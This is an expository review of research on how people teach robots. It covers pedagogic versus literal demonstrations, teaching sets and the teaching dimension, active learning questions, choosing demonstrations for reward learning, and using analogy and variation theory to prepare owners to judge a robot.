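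They tested this in two online experiments with 60 participants each. In the first, people moved across a grid towards one of three goals. Half of them, the "doing" group, earned a bonus for reaching the goal. The bonus for the other half, the "showing" group, depended on how well a partner did after seeing their route. Arriving at a goal already reveals which one it is, but the showing group still tended to choose routes that revealed it earlier. For the two goals where the model predicted a difference, they did so on an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for the doing group. For the third goal, the model predicted no difference, but the showing group swerved more.

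The second experiment is closer to teaching a reward function. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or carry a two-point penalty, which gives eight possible reward functions. Participants knew which colours were safe. Those doing the task took efficient routes to the goal, while those demonstrating it visited more kinds of safe tile and stayed on coloured tiles when plain ones were available. The demonstrators also revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the other group.

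These loops are good evidence about the rewards, even though they look pointless. If stepping on a cyan tile lost two points, each unnecessary step onto one would be an unlikely mistake, and these small probabilities multiply, making the whole route very unlikely. Ho and colleagues gave both sets of routes to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm that did not model teaching. Overall, it recovered the true rewards better from showing than from doing.

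Participants lost nothing by looping, because there was no penalty for crossing safe tiles and nothing they could spill. With a real arm, every extra pass takes time and effort. Exaggerated demonstrations can also mislead robots that copy actions instead of inferring rewards. If the owner swings the mug in an exaggerated arc to draw attention to the laptop, a robot trained by behavioural cloning will learn to swing mugs that way.

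Ho, Cushman and colleagues describe such demonstrations as ordinary acts with a second layer of meaning. A pause or a repetition can carry a message, but only if the observer understands that the demonstrator intends one. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, tested this by showing people earlier demonstrations and telling some that the demonstrator had meant to communicate and others that the demonstrator had not. People learned better when the demonstrator really had been showing the task, and also when they believed the demonstrator had been.

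### Literal and pedagogic robots

If people learn more by assuming they are being taught, it seems robots should assume it too. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens when a robot wrongly assumes it is being taught.

A *literal* person just does the task, while a *pedagogic* person chooses her behaviour to inform a literal robot. A literal robot assumes that the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes that she is pedagogic. In Milli and Dragan's example, a robot has to find out whether it may walk on the grass, and it sees a person take the pavement. If grass were allowed, a literal person would have been equally likely to take either route, so a literal robot that started at 0.5 gives "keep off the grass" a probability of 2/3. A pedagogic person would have walked on the grass to show that it was allowed, so a pedagogic robot becomes certain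 that it must keep off. This certainty is unfounded if the person was literal and happened to take the pavement.

Milli and Dragan prove a ranking for any task in which the person and the robot share the same payoff $U$. Write $U_{PL}$ for the payoff when a pedagogic person teaches a literal robot, and name the other pairs in the same way, with the person's letter first. Then

$$U_{PP} \ge U_{PL} \ge U_{LL} \ge U_{LP}$$

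The first inequality holds because the pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic person. The second holds because a pedagogic person adapts to the literal robot and does at least as well with it as a literal person would. The third holds because the literal robot is the best partner for a literal person.

The mug example shows the size of these gaps. The robot's penalty is the square of the probability it gives to the wrong rule, and the two rules are equally common. Suppose the robot assumes the owner picks at random, and she does. If her rule is "mugs", the robot gives the wrong rule a probability of 1/3, for a penalty of 1/9. If her rule is "containers", the penalty is 4/9 when she shows a mug, which happens half the time, and zero otherwise. The average penalty across both rules is 0.167. The same calculation gives the other three values.

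| | Owner picks at random | Owner picks to be helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Robot assumes random picking | 0.167 | 0.111 |
| Robot assumes helpful picking | 0.180 | 0.100 |

Most of the benefit comes from the owner's helpful picking, which cuts the penalty by a third even if the robot doesn't account for it. Accounting for it reduces the penalty by only another 0.011. This fits Milli and Dragan's suggestion that making robots easier to teach may achieve more than giving them more elaborate assumptions about teachers.

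The proof shows that a literal robot with a pedagogic person does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person. It does not settle which robot to build, because a designer cannot choose the person and has to choose one robot for both kinds of owner. In the mug example, assuming helpfulness improves the robot's result by 0.011 with a helpful owner and worsens it by 0.013 with a random one, so the assumption helps on average if more than about 55% of owners are helpful. In another task, the break-even point could be much higher or lower.

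### What happened with real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan therefore also used the routes that people had produced in the coloured-tile experiment. Each robot guessed which of the eight reward functions was the true one. As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot with literal people did significantly worse than the literal robot with pedagogic people. But even when people were trying to teach, the literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogic robot, though not significantly. The pedagogic robot had done better in simulations where the teachers behaved exactly as the pedagogic model describes.

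One reason is that people who are asked to teach don't all do it the same way. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people who were just doing the task, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of those who were showing how to do it. When Milli and Dragan simulated teachers with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

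That still doesn't explain the result, because even at 90% the pedagogic robot would have beaten the literal one. Real teachers must have departed from the model in other, unidentified ways. The researchers also tried a model in which a person mixes literal and pedagogic actions. It predicted the routes far better than either pure model, yet a pedagogic robot that used it did no better at finding the reward.

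This is possible because predicting what a teacher does and inferring what she wants are different problems. Milli and Dragan prove this with a small made-up data set, which can be restated as routes past the laptop. Of three owners who want to protect the laptop, two take a wide arc and one makes a slight detour. Of six others who care only about the length of the route, four go straight over the laptop and two make a slight detour. Only the slight detour is ambiguous, because owners of both kinds take it.

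Model A correctly predicts that one third of each group makes the slight detour. Model B wrongly predicts that two thirds of the owners who care only about length make it. Under model A, both kinds of owner are equally likely to make a slight detour, so a robot with equal priors assigns 0.5 to the truth in all three cases, and the product of these probabilities is 0.125. Under model B, the robot assigns 2/3 to "only length matters", which is true in two of the three cases, and 1/3 to the truth in the other, so the product is 0.148. Model B gives better inferences because its error happens to cancel an error in the robot's prior, which treats the two kinds of owner as equally common when twice as many care only about length.

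A model of the teacher that predicts demonstrations accurately may still lead the robot to infer the wrong aims. To test for this, a designer has to collect demonstrations from people whose aims she knows and see how often the robot infers those aims correctly.

### Learning how the owner teaches

A robot need not settle on one assumption in advance. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, have it infer the owner's teaching strategy, written $\sigma$ here, together with the reward:

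$$P(R, \sigma \mid a) \propto P(a \mid s, R, \sigma)\,P(R, \sigma)$$

In the kitchen example, the robot might start by assuming that the owner is equally likely to pick objects at random or to pick them helpfully. If she shows it a mug, the probability of "mugs" rises to 0.73, between the earlier 0.67 and 0.80. If she shows it a bowl instead, the rule must be "containers". Under that rule, a helpful owner would show something other than a mug three times out of four, and an owner picking at random would do so only half the time, so the probability that she picks helpfully rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The robot can use this estimate when she teaches it the next rule.

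Losey and O'Malley use the example of sorting screws. The user points out one short screw, picked either at random or because it is the most informative, meaning close to the longest that still counts as short. Over 100,000 simulated users, a robot that learned the user's strategy as it went along made fewer sorting errors than robots with a fixed assumption about the strategy. On the first screw, it did no better than a robot that averaged across both strategies without updating, because it had not yet learned anything about the user. When 90% of users chose the most informative screws but the robot initially assumed that only half did, its performance still converged to that of a robot that knew each user's strategy.

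They then simulated users demonstrating routes on a grid. A number described each user's strategy, from −1 for favouring low-reward squares to 1 for favouring high-reward ones. A robot that inferred this number behaved better than one that fixed it at −1 or 1, even when some of the user's moves were random. But those values are the two extremes, and the comparison did not include a robot that fixed the number at 0, the usual noisily rational assumption.

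No people took part in either test. The method also assumes that a user's strategy stays the same, although Losey and O'Malley say that the robot could gradually forget old evidence to allow for change. Given Milli and Dragan's results, a strategy missing from the robot's list is the greater concern. The random moves cover a simple case of this, but people probably depart from a model in more systematic ways.

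### Learning from the examples the teacher passes over

Some tasks have too many possible rewards to list and compare one by one. For these, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, add the teacher's intentions to ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights a little after each example. In every round the teacher sees a small batch of examples and the learner's current answers, and picks the example that she thinks will help most. The learner updates its weights $w$ by

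$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, g_{\text{chosen}} - 2\kappa\eta^2\,\bigl(g_{\text{chosen}} - \bar g\bigr)$$

Here $g_{\text{chosen}}$ is the direction in which the error on the chosen example grows fastest, and $\eta$ is the step size. The first subtraction is the ordinary update. The second uses the difference between $g_{\text{chosen}}$ and $\bar g$, the average of these directions over the batch, in which examples count more if a helpful teacher would be likely to pick them. This moves the weights further in the direction that sets the chosen example apart. The constant $\kappa$ reflects how strongly the learner believes that the teacher chose the best example, and when $\kappa = 0$ only the ordinary update remains.

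With simulated teachers, this learner learned faster than an ordinary one on regression, image classification and inverse reinforcement learning, even when it saw only one of the examples the teacher had not chosen. Yuan and colleagues also simulated a teacher who always picked the least helpful example. A learner that knew how this teacher chose, and made $\kappa$ negative to account for it, still learned well, while an ordinary learner barely improved.

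They then asked people to teach the colours of a five-by-five map, on which some squares were good, some bad and some neutral. In each round the person saw the learner's current beliefs and ten arrows, each suggesting a move from one square, and picked the most helpful arrow. Each person taught both an ordinary learner and a teacher-aware one. The teacher-aware learner did significantly better on every map, though not as well as with a simulated teacher. The advantage disappeared when the teacher picked arrows at random. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to over-interpretation, because the learner treated random choices as if they had been made for a reason.

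Milli and Dragan, by contrast, found no benefit from assuming that people were teaching, but the two groups of teachers had very different tasks. Yuan's participants could see what the learner believed and chose from ten options that the learner also knew. Participants in the tile experiment made up a whole route for someone they never saw, and they also earned points for their own route. The robot had to guess which other routes they had considered, and a wrong guess would change what it inferred from the route they took. This difference in tasks probably explains much of the disagreement, although nobody has varied these conditions within a single experiment.

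If it does, the designer can influence which assumption is correct. If a robot sets out a mug, a bowl and a jar and asks the owner to pick the one that best shows what belongs on the shelf, it has some reason to treat her choice as deliberate. If it only watches her tidy up after breakfast, it should use the literal reading. It can also avoid the problem by holding up a bowl and asking whether that belongs on the shelf too. Her answer shows whether she means "mugs" or "containers", without any assumption about how she chooses examples.

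## Choosing which examples to show

Holding up a bowl works because a bowl is a container but not a mug. More generally, an example is useful when the rules the robot is still considering would classify it differently.

### The smallest set that works

A *teaching set* for a concept is a group of labelled examples that fits this concept and no other concept the learner is considering. The *teaching dimension* of the concept is the size of its smallest teaching set. Goldman and Kearns introduced this measure in 1995. If "mugs" and "containers" are the only possibilities, each has a teaching dimension of 1, because one bowl labelled yes or no is enough to tell them apart.

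A real robot would consider more rules. Suppose it measures whether a container has a handle, whether it is blue or white, and whether it is small or large. For each feature, a rule can require one value, require the other, or ignore the feature, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 rules. The owner's rule is "has a handle".

| Example | Does it belong? | Rules left |
|---|---|---|
| Small blue mug | Yes | 8 |
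| Small blue bowl | No | 4 |
| Large white mug | Yes | 1 |

The small mug and the small bowl are a matched pair because, to this robot, they differ only in the handle. The handle must therefore explain the different answers. A large white bowl would have been a much worse second example because the robot could have attributed the "no" to colour or size, and seven of the eight rules would still have been possible.

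Suppose instead that the owner picks a container at random from a table with one of each of the eight possible kinds, says whether it belongs, and puts it back before picking again. She will need 7.6 examples on average, and the chance that three will be enough is less than one in ten.

The same approach works for any rule that requires certain values of certain features. The teacher shows one thing that fits, then another that fits but differs in everything irrelevant. After that she shows things that don't fit because a single important feature has changed. With $r$ important features out of $n$, the teaching dimension is

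$$\min(r+2,\; n+1)$$

The second term applies when every feature matters, since the second positive example is then unnecessary. *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2011) compares teaching with chosen examples to learning from random ones. Seven well-chosen examples can teach any such rule about six yes-or-no features. With random examples, a standard formula gives 96, even for just a 95% chance of learning a rule with at most 10% errors. The formula covers the worst case, so the usual gap is smaller.

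Some concepts are a limit on a scale, such as how close to the laptop is too close. A teacher can show such a limit with two examples, one just on each side of it. In *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners*, Zhu (2012) compares this with learning from random examples and with letting the learner choose its own questions. After $n$ random examples, the remaining error is roughly proportional to $1/n$. A learner that chooses its own questions can halve the error with each one, so a robot would need six questions to find a limit that could be any of 64 distances.

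All these counts apply to a teacher who knows which features the robot measures. An owner may think that a mug and a bowl from the same set differ only in the handle, but the robot also measures the width of the opening.

### How people choose examples

In *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners* (2010), Cakmak and Thomaz had 24 people use coloured paper shapes to teach the word "house" to Simon, a humanoid robot. A house was a pink triangle on top of a square. The colour of the square and the sizes of the two pieces did not matter. That left three relevant features out of six, so a person could teach the rule with five examples.

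Of the 24 people, 22 started with a house. But only two showed another house that differed from the first in every irrelevant feature, and only about a third of the negative examples were as informative as they could have been. Six people narrowed the possibilities down to the right rule, taking an average of 10.7 examples, or about 19 steps counting their test questions to the robot.

In a second experiment, 20 people taught a simulated Simon two concepts. They taught "house" without advice. Before they taught "ice cream", ten were told only to use as few examples and questions as possible, and the other ten were told the optimal strategy in everyday words. The score in the last column, from 0 to 1, measures how well the robot classified objects, averaged over the first five examples.

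| Teachers | Left only the right rule | Robot classified everything correctly | Early score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot, no advice (24) | 25% | 58% | 0.36 |
| Simulated robot, no advice (20) | 40% | 90% | 0.42 |
| Asked to be brief (10) | 20% | 70% | 0.52 |
| Given the strategy (10) | 30% | 90% | 0.72 |
| Perfect teacher | 100% | 100% | 0.82 |

People who were asked to be brief gave much the same mix of good and bad examples as before, and some stopped too early. The strategy made teaching significantly faster than the request for brevity did. People given the strategy took longer over each step, 18 seconds instead of 10, but the estimated time until the robot classified everything correctly fell from 86 seconds to 56. Some of that improvement may be due to practice, since "ice cream" always came second, but practice can't explain the difference between the two groups because both had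 it.

Seven of the ten people with the strategy managed the large jump between positive examples, but only one taught the concept in five examples, because of problems with the negative examples. Many people changed the same important feature twice, as if they had followed a green cone with an orange one, and the second change taught the robot nothing new.

People also make negative examples that differ too much from the positive ones. Ramaraj, Ortiz and Mohan (2021), in *Unpacking Human Teachers' Intentions for Natural Interactive Task Learning*, asked ten people to teach a simulated robot, played by a researcher, to build walls. One participant built a blue wall, then scattered the pieces and said that this was not a blue wall. The scattered pieces might help a robot learn what a wall is, but the participant needed a different example, such as a red wall, to show that the colour matters.

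*How Do Humans Teach* (Khan, Zhu and Mutlu, 2011) studied how people teach a concept defined by a threshold on a scale. In the experiment, 31 people arranged photo cards along a ruler by how easily they could pick up each object with one hand. They labelled each card "graspable" or "not graspable", then taught a robot by holding up about eight cards on average. The smallest set that could teach the concept was the two cards on either side of the dividing line.

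None of the participants started there. Twenty began with the object they had rated most graspable, and six with the least graspable. Most said afterwards that they had wanted to start with clear examples. Fourteen showed one graspable and one ungraspable object early on and generally worked inwards from the extremes. Another 14 mostly moved along the scale from one end to the other, and three showed only graspable objects.

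Khan and colleagues offer an explanation for working inwards: the robot might be looking at the wrong feature. Put the true limit at ½ on a scale from 0 to 1, and let the teacher show a positive example at $a$ and a negative one at $1-a$. The two examples also differ by chance in irrelevant features, and these differences add up to $c$. If the robot picks at random among all the limits, on any feature, that fit the examples, its expected error is lowest at

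$$a = \frac{\sqrt{c^2 + 2c} - c + 1}{2}$$

With ten features, $c$ averages 3 and the best $a$ is 0.94, close to the extreme. With each further pair, an irrelevant feature is less likely to fit all the labels by chance, so $c$ shrinks. The best $a$ falls to about 0.82, 0.70 and 0.61 for the next three pairs.

The formula also shows that the owner can skip the extremes if her two examples match in every irrelevant feature, because then $c$ is zero and the best $a$ is ½, right at the limit. For example, she could carry the same mug past the laptop twice at the same speed and height, changing only the distance.

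Khan and colleagues developed this explanation after seeing the results, and it covers fewer than half of their participants. Their robot did not learn or respond, so participants could not adjust their teaching to its mistakes.

### Letting the robot ask

In *active learning*, the robot chooses the example and the person labels it. This is useful for negative examples, which people find difficult to choose. After seeing two different mugs, the robot can choose to ask about a bowl.

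The robot is less good at choosing examples at the start, when it has seen only one mug and doesn't know which features are irrelevant. If it changes several features and the owner says the result isn't a mug, it can't tell which change was responsible, so it has to change one at a time. The owner already knows that colour and size don't matter and can change both in one example.

In their follow-up, Cakmak and Thomaz therefore divided the work between the person and the robot. As advised, ten people first gave two positive examples that differed in every irrelevant feature, then pressed an "Any questions?" button until the robot had no more questions. All ten taught the exact rule with the minimum number of examples or close to it. Another ten could press the button whenever they liked but got no advice about which examples to give first. Their examples were significantly less informative,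 so the button alone did not make people good teachers.

How often a robot asks questions also affects the person teaching it. *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak et al., 2010) compared a robot that never asked questions with three that did: one that asked constantly, one that asked only under certain conditions, and one that asked only on request. All three learned more accurately from fewer examples, and people found them more intelligent and easier to teach. But people often found the constant questions annoying, and had a poorer idea of what that robot had learned. They preferred to decide for themselves when the robot could ask.

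That poorer understanding matters because a teacher who doesn't know what the robot has learned can't choose the next example well. It is also a little surprising, since a question shows the teacher where the robot is unsure. In *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz had Simon ask questions through gestures for this reason. A few questions probably help the teacher follow what the robot is learning, but a constant stream leaves her answering without a plan of her own.

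The robot can also ask different kinds of question, which Cakmak and Thomaz's *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* divides into label questions ("Does this belong?"), demonstration questions ("Can you show me how to carry this?") and feature questions ("Does the colour matter?"). When volunteers acted as the robot, about 82% of their questions were feature questions, according to Neuroscience News' *Teach Your Robot Well*. Georgia Tech reports that 72% of participants called feature questions the smartest kind.

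Instead of using an example, the robot can ask the owner whether a particular feature matters, so nobody has to find a suitable bowl. This only works if she can state what her rule depends on. For "carried safely", she may find it easier to judge a movement than to say whether wrist angle matters.

### Choosing demonstrations and rooms

A demonstration of carrying narrows down the possible weights of a reward function. Suppose the owner would walk up to 2 metres further to avoid carrying a mug over the laptop, so her penalty for passing over it is $p = 2$ metres. The robot has to infer $p$. For simplicity, we assume she always takes the route she prefers.

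With the room as it is, the detour adds 0.4 metres. She takes it, so $p$ is at least 0.4, and ten more demonstrations in the same layout would add nothing. She then moves the desk so that the detour adds 1.8 metres, and still takes it. She moves the desk again so that the detour adds 2.5 metres, and this time she goes over the laptop. These three demonstrations put $p$ between 1.8 and 2.5. The most useful layouts are those where she is nearly indifferent between the two routes, just as the most useful examples of a limit are those close to it.

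*Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* (Zayanov, Melo and Lopes, 2023) describes two methods for automatically choosing demonstrations when a reward has many weights. Cakmak and Lopes's method chooses the demonstration that leaves the smallest volume of possible weights. Brown and Niekum's method searches for the fewest demonstrations that rule out as many weights as the complete optimal policy would.

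Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, extend the idea to several signals and several environments. For a perfectly reliable teacher, they turn every signal into one or more inequalities of the form

$$w \cdot \bigl(\Phi(\text{better}) - \Phi(\text{worse})\bigr) \ge 0$$

where $w$ holds the weights and $\Phi$ the feature totals of a route. The signals differ in which routes they compare.

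| Signal | Better route | Worse route |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The one shown | Any other from the same start |
| Comparison | The one chosen | Any other route at all |
| Correction | The corrected one | The robot's own, from the same start |
| Emergency stop | Staying where the robot stopped | Carrying on |

In a small grid world, demonstrations ruled out the most weights for every number of signals from 1 to 20, because each demonstration gives many inequalities that the weights must satisfy. Comparisons did almost as well with 15 to 20 signals. With unlimited signals, comparisons ruled out the most weights, because they can also rank two poor routes, which a demonstration of the best route never does.

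This second result follows almost directly from the definitions, since every other signal is a special case of comparing two routes. The results for small budgets are more useful to a designer, but they measure the budget by the number of signals rather than the effort they take. An owner can make several comparisons in the time it takes to guide an arm across a room.

Larian and colleagues also prove that unlimited feedback in one environment may not be enough. Suppose a cup always stands beside the laptop, so that every route passes both or neither. Shifting some of the penalty from the laptop to the cup then changes no comparison between routes. If $u$ is such a shift, then for every pair of routes in that room

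$$u \cdot \Delta\Phi = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad (w + \varepsilon u)\cdot\Delta\Phi = w\cdot\Delta\Phi$$

Here $\Delta\Phi$ is the difference between the two routes' feature totals and $\varepsilon$ is the size of the shift. Moving the cup once can reveal which object the owner cares about, which no signal from the unchanged room can do.

Their algorithm lists every inequality that the available environments could provide. It repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most new ones, then picks signals within the chosen environments in the same way. They tested it on two sets of 50 simulated layouts, one of plain grids and one with lava to avoid, and held back ten layouts from each. The learned rewards led to perfect behaviour on the held-back grids with every type of signal, and to nearly perfect behaviour in the lava layouts. The same number of randomly chosen signals did worse throughout.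 Random comparisons were especially poor around lava, because the two routes being compared rarely differed in whether they touched it.

These teachers were all simulated, knew the true reward and made no mistakes. An owner can't list thousands of inequalities, but she can move the desk, which produced most of the benefit in the laptop example.

A teacher can also adapt to what the learner already does. In a simulated driving task, the automated teacher in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) mostly chose roads with features the learner had not yet mastered, such as grass and pedestrians. That teacher has to watch the learner many times from every starting point, which would take far too long in a kitchen. In a method by Zayanov and colleagues, the teacher watches only one attempt per round, from a starting point it picks. It then estimates the learner's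 current reward and shows a route that a good driver would probably take but this learner probably wouldn't. Zayanov and colleagues also tested their method only in a driving simulation.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary people can plan a course of lessons. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) reports a study in which a learning program did better with sequences of tasks designed by non-experts than when it learned the final task from scratch.

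### Varying the data for a large robot policy

The robots in the paper-shape experiments kept a list of rules, and one example could eliminate half of them. A large neural network policy has no such list, and one demonstration with a bowl among a thousand with mugs will hardly change it, so the small numbers above do not apply.

The reason for varying examples still applies. If every demonstration uses the same table, then the table, the lighting and the camera angle predict the right movement as well as the mug does, and the network may rely on any of them. *APT* described the same problem with instructions.

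People don't reliably prevent this. *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching* (2020) examined the photographs that non-experts took to train an object recogniser. Almost all of them (98 people) included the product's logo or label, on average in 85% of their pictures, which is sensible because a logo identifies a product well. But 11 people took training photographs with no background, and the same number did so for their test photographs. Test photographs with no background can't show whether the recogniser would fail on a cluttered table.

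Suppose a team wants a policy to work with five mugs, five rooms and five camera positions. It could divide up the work in several ways:

| Plan | Arrangements | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Change everything each time | 5 | Each mug appears in only one room |
| Change one thing at a time from a standard setting | 13 | New mugs appear only in the standard room |
| Include every pair of values once | 25 | Most three-way combinations are missing |
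| Include every combination | 125 | Cost |

The plans that take less work are enough only if the policy can combine what it has learned, for example by handling a mug in the office after seeing it only in the kitchen. The team can check this by leaving some combinations out of training and testing the policy on them.

When the number of demonstrations is limited, the theory of teaching sets can help in choosing them. As a general rule for training classifiers, Cakmak and Thomaz propose that examples that fit the concept should vary widely, while examples that don't fit should differ only slightly from those that do. For the policy, this means changing the room, the lighting and the camera together while keeping the task the same. It also means recording pairs of demonstrations in which only the important thing changes. For example, one demonstration could follow the instruction to fetch the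 mug and the next the instruction to fetch the bowl, on the same table and with the same camera. Because the scenes are identical, the policy can get both right only by using the instruction.

### Choosing the next example

An owner can apply the same reasoning without any mathematics:

1. Think of another explanation that fits everything the robot has seen. If all the mugs so far were blue, it may have learned "blue".
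2. Find a case where the two explanations disagree, such as a white mug, and let the robot try it before giving the answer. If it gets the case right, look for a different weakness.
3. To show that something doesn't matter, change it along with everything else that doesn't matter, and keep the answer "yes".
4. To show that something does matter, change only that, and give the answer "no". Then move on to a different feature.
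5. For a movement, rearrange the room before repeating the demonstration. Choose a layout where the right route isn't obvious.
6. When no further weakness comes to mind, ask the robot whether it has any questions.

A robot trained on a poor set of examples often seems to succeed at first. It performs perfectly in the place where it learned, and more examples from there change nothing. Then it fails when someone changes the tablecloth or moves the camera, or it reaches for the usual spot when the mug isn't there. If the owner suspects that it has learned to recognize the table instead of the mug, she can put a bowl on the usual table and a mug on a different one, then ask for the mug. If the robot brings the bowl, it needs examples from other tables and examples of bowls on the usual table.

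## Preparing the teacher to judge the robot

An owner who has seen only successful trips has little reason to suspect that her robot recognises the table instead of the mug. Yet methods that learn from people's reactions usually rely on her to notice such mistakes. She watches the robot for a while, then praises it, criticises it or picks the better of two movements. According to Booth and colleagues, these methods rest on the idea that "you know it when you see it". They argue that people must first learn what the robot can and cannot do.

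Some tasks need little preparation. Anyone can say "good robot" while a simulated car stays on the road and "bad robot" when the car leaves it, because they only have to judge what has just happened. Judging a policy is harder, because a policy includes what the robot would do on trips nobody has seen.

Suppose the robot carries a mug past the desk three times, clearing the laptop by 30 centimetres each time, and the owner says "good" every time. The robot may be keeping its distance from the laptop, or it may be taking a straight line to the shelf that happens to miss the laptop, and she can't tell which by watching. In the second case, her praise strengthens a policy that will carry the mug over the laptop if she moves the desk into the robot's path.

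Booth and colleagues describe two other ways to go wrong. The owner may expect something the robot's body can't do, and keep criticising the arm for not bending its wrist as far as hers. Or the robot may be working towards a good solution she hadn't thought of, which looks wrong at first. There is some evidence that people cope well with this second problem. In a user study by Cederborg's group, real teachers did better than simulated ones. The simulated teachers criticised anything that departed from their plan, while the real ones adapted to other strategies that were just as good.

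People learn something about a robot by watching it, but how much this helps them on harder tasks is disputed. Even SABL and COACH, two methods that account for the teacher's habits and the robot's current skill, were tested on tasks that people could judge after a short look.

### Finding a familiar case

People tend to compare unfamiliar things with things they know. In *analogical transfer*, a person uses a familiar case, the *base*, to draw conclusions about an unfamiliar one, the *target*. She has to find a base, match its parts to those of the target, and check the conclusions that follow.

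When the owner watches the arm carry a full mug, she may think of a waiter carrying a tray of glasses. The gripper corresponds to the waiter's hand and the mug to the glasses. A waiter slows down before a corner, so she expects the arm to do the same. But if the robot can't detect whether the mug is full, it may take the corner at full speed.

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) studied this kind of reasoning with a medical puzzle. A doctor wants to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays would harm neither. The doctor can solve the problem by sending weak rays from several directions at once, so that they meet at the tumour.

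Beforehand, participants read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads to it are mined so that small groups can pass safely, but a large force would set off the mines. The general splits up his army, sends a group down each road and has them all arrive together. The fortress corresponds to the tumour and the army to the rays. The match isn't perfect, because the mines would destroy the army, whereas the rays are in no danger.

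About 10% of people found this solution without reading any story, according to Pedone et al. (2001). Those who had read the fortress story tended to find it if the experimenter suggested using the story, but only about 20% used the story unprompted. The main obstacle was noticing that the story was relevant, not remembering it. In one experiment, people memorised the story along with two unrelated ones, and they could still recall it and apply it when told to.

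Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, tried to make a single story more useful by asking people to summarise it, by stating its principle, or by adding a diagram. None of this helped much. Using two stories worked better, such as the military one and another about fighting a fire. People who described what the stories had in common often worked out a *schema*, a general description of the problem and its solution. The statements and diagrams also helped when there were two stories, according to the abstract on CAUSEweb, a statistics education website.

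Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) add that people whose descriptions captured more of the shared solution were more likely to solve the puzzle, with or without a hint. That alone doesn't prove that the schema helped, since people who are good at puzzles may also write better descriptions. The advantage of two stories over one is stronger evidence that it did.

People also need to compare the two examples. Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner (2003), in *Analogical Learning in Negotiation Teams*, gave teams of negotiators two training cases. Teams that compared the cases were more likely to use the strategy in a new face-to-face negotiation than teams that analysed them separately, and separate analysis was no better than no training. Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003), in *Learning and Transfer*, also found that novices did markedly better when they compared cases, and that more help with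 the comparison led to more transfer. In a later review, Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) call comparison the best-established way to help people apply a principle to new cases. Results are less consistent for alternatives such as having learners explain an example to themselves.

An owner who watches one trip in the morning and another in the evening is much like the teams that studied their cases separately. An interface could instead play the two trips side by side, starting them together, and ask her what they have in common. This is *structural alignment*, which means presenting two cases so that people can match corresponding parts and see the differences.

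The robot's appearance can also suggest a base, sometimes the wrong one. Booth and colleagues give the example of a delivery robot that looks like a car. Passers-by will expect it to move like a car, but its wheels may let it slide sideways. Takayama's group used the same tendency to help people. Robots often pause to plan and then catch people off guard when they start moving, so the group borrowed the gestures that animated characters make before they act.

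These experiments may overstate how much an owner would remember. Catrambone and Holyoak point out that most of them gave people the new problem immediately after the examples. When other researchers added a six-minute gap, they found only weak transfer, and none if the setting changed too. An owner who watches training clips on her phone at work and judges the robot at home that evening faces both a delay and a change of setting. It would be safer to show her the clips in the kitchen, just before she starts judging.

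### Noticing what can vary

Analogy helps the owner use what she already knows, but she may still overlook something important about the robot. According to *variation theory*, which the educational researcher Ference Marton developed, a person has to see a property vary before she can properly grasp its role. If the robot always passes the laptop at 30 centimetres, the owner has no reason to think about distance. She may not realise that it could pass at 10 centimetres, or that she would mind if it did.

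In Marton's theory, colour is an *aspect* and red is a *feature*, so his aspects correspond to what roboticists call features. A *critical aspect* is one that a person must notice in order to grasp the concept. For each aspect in turn, the learner goes through four steps:

1. **Repetition.** Everything stays the same. The owner watches the robot make the same trip more than once.
2. **Contrast.** Only the aspect in question changes.
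3. **Generalisation.** That aspect stays fixed while everything else changes.
4. **Fusion.** Everything changes at once, as it does in ordinary life.

Contrast comes before generalisation because a person who has not yet noticed an aspect is unlikely to notice that it is staying the same.

Booth and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which Quilici and Mayer had students learn from one or three statistics word problems, whose superficial details either varied or stayed constant. If one problem is about rainfall, another about typing speed and a third about exam marks, a student can see more easily that they share only the method. Students who studied several varied examples did best, and those with the least mathematical knowledge benefited most. In 1994, Paas and Van Merriënboer had found that more varied geometry examples helped students solve new problems better and with less mental effort.

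Both experiments support generalisation, since the underlying method stayed the same while the details changed. The two stories about converging forces also support it, but none of this shows that a contrast has to come first.

### The odds of seeing a clean contrast

Without a planned sequence, the owner sees whatever happens to occur. Suppose she watches clips that vary at random over three aspects: the object, the position of the desk and the robot's speed. Each aspect has three equally likely values. Two clips have the same value of an aspect one time in three, so the probability that they differ in exactly one aspect is

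$$3 \times \frac{2}{3} \times \left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^2 = \frac{2}{9} \approx 22\%$$

With six such aspects, it falls to

$$6 \times \frac{2}{3} \times \left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^5 = \frac{4}{243} \approx 1.6\%$$

Isolating one particular aspect is even harder. Two random clips differ only in speed about 7% of the time when there are three aspects, and about 0.3% of the time (one pair in 365) when there are six. A designer could contrast every value of all six aspects with a standard trip using just 13 clips: the standard trip and two variations for each aspect.

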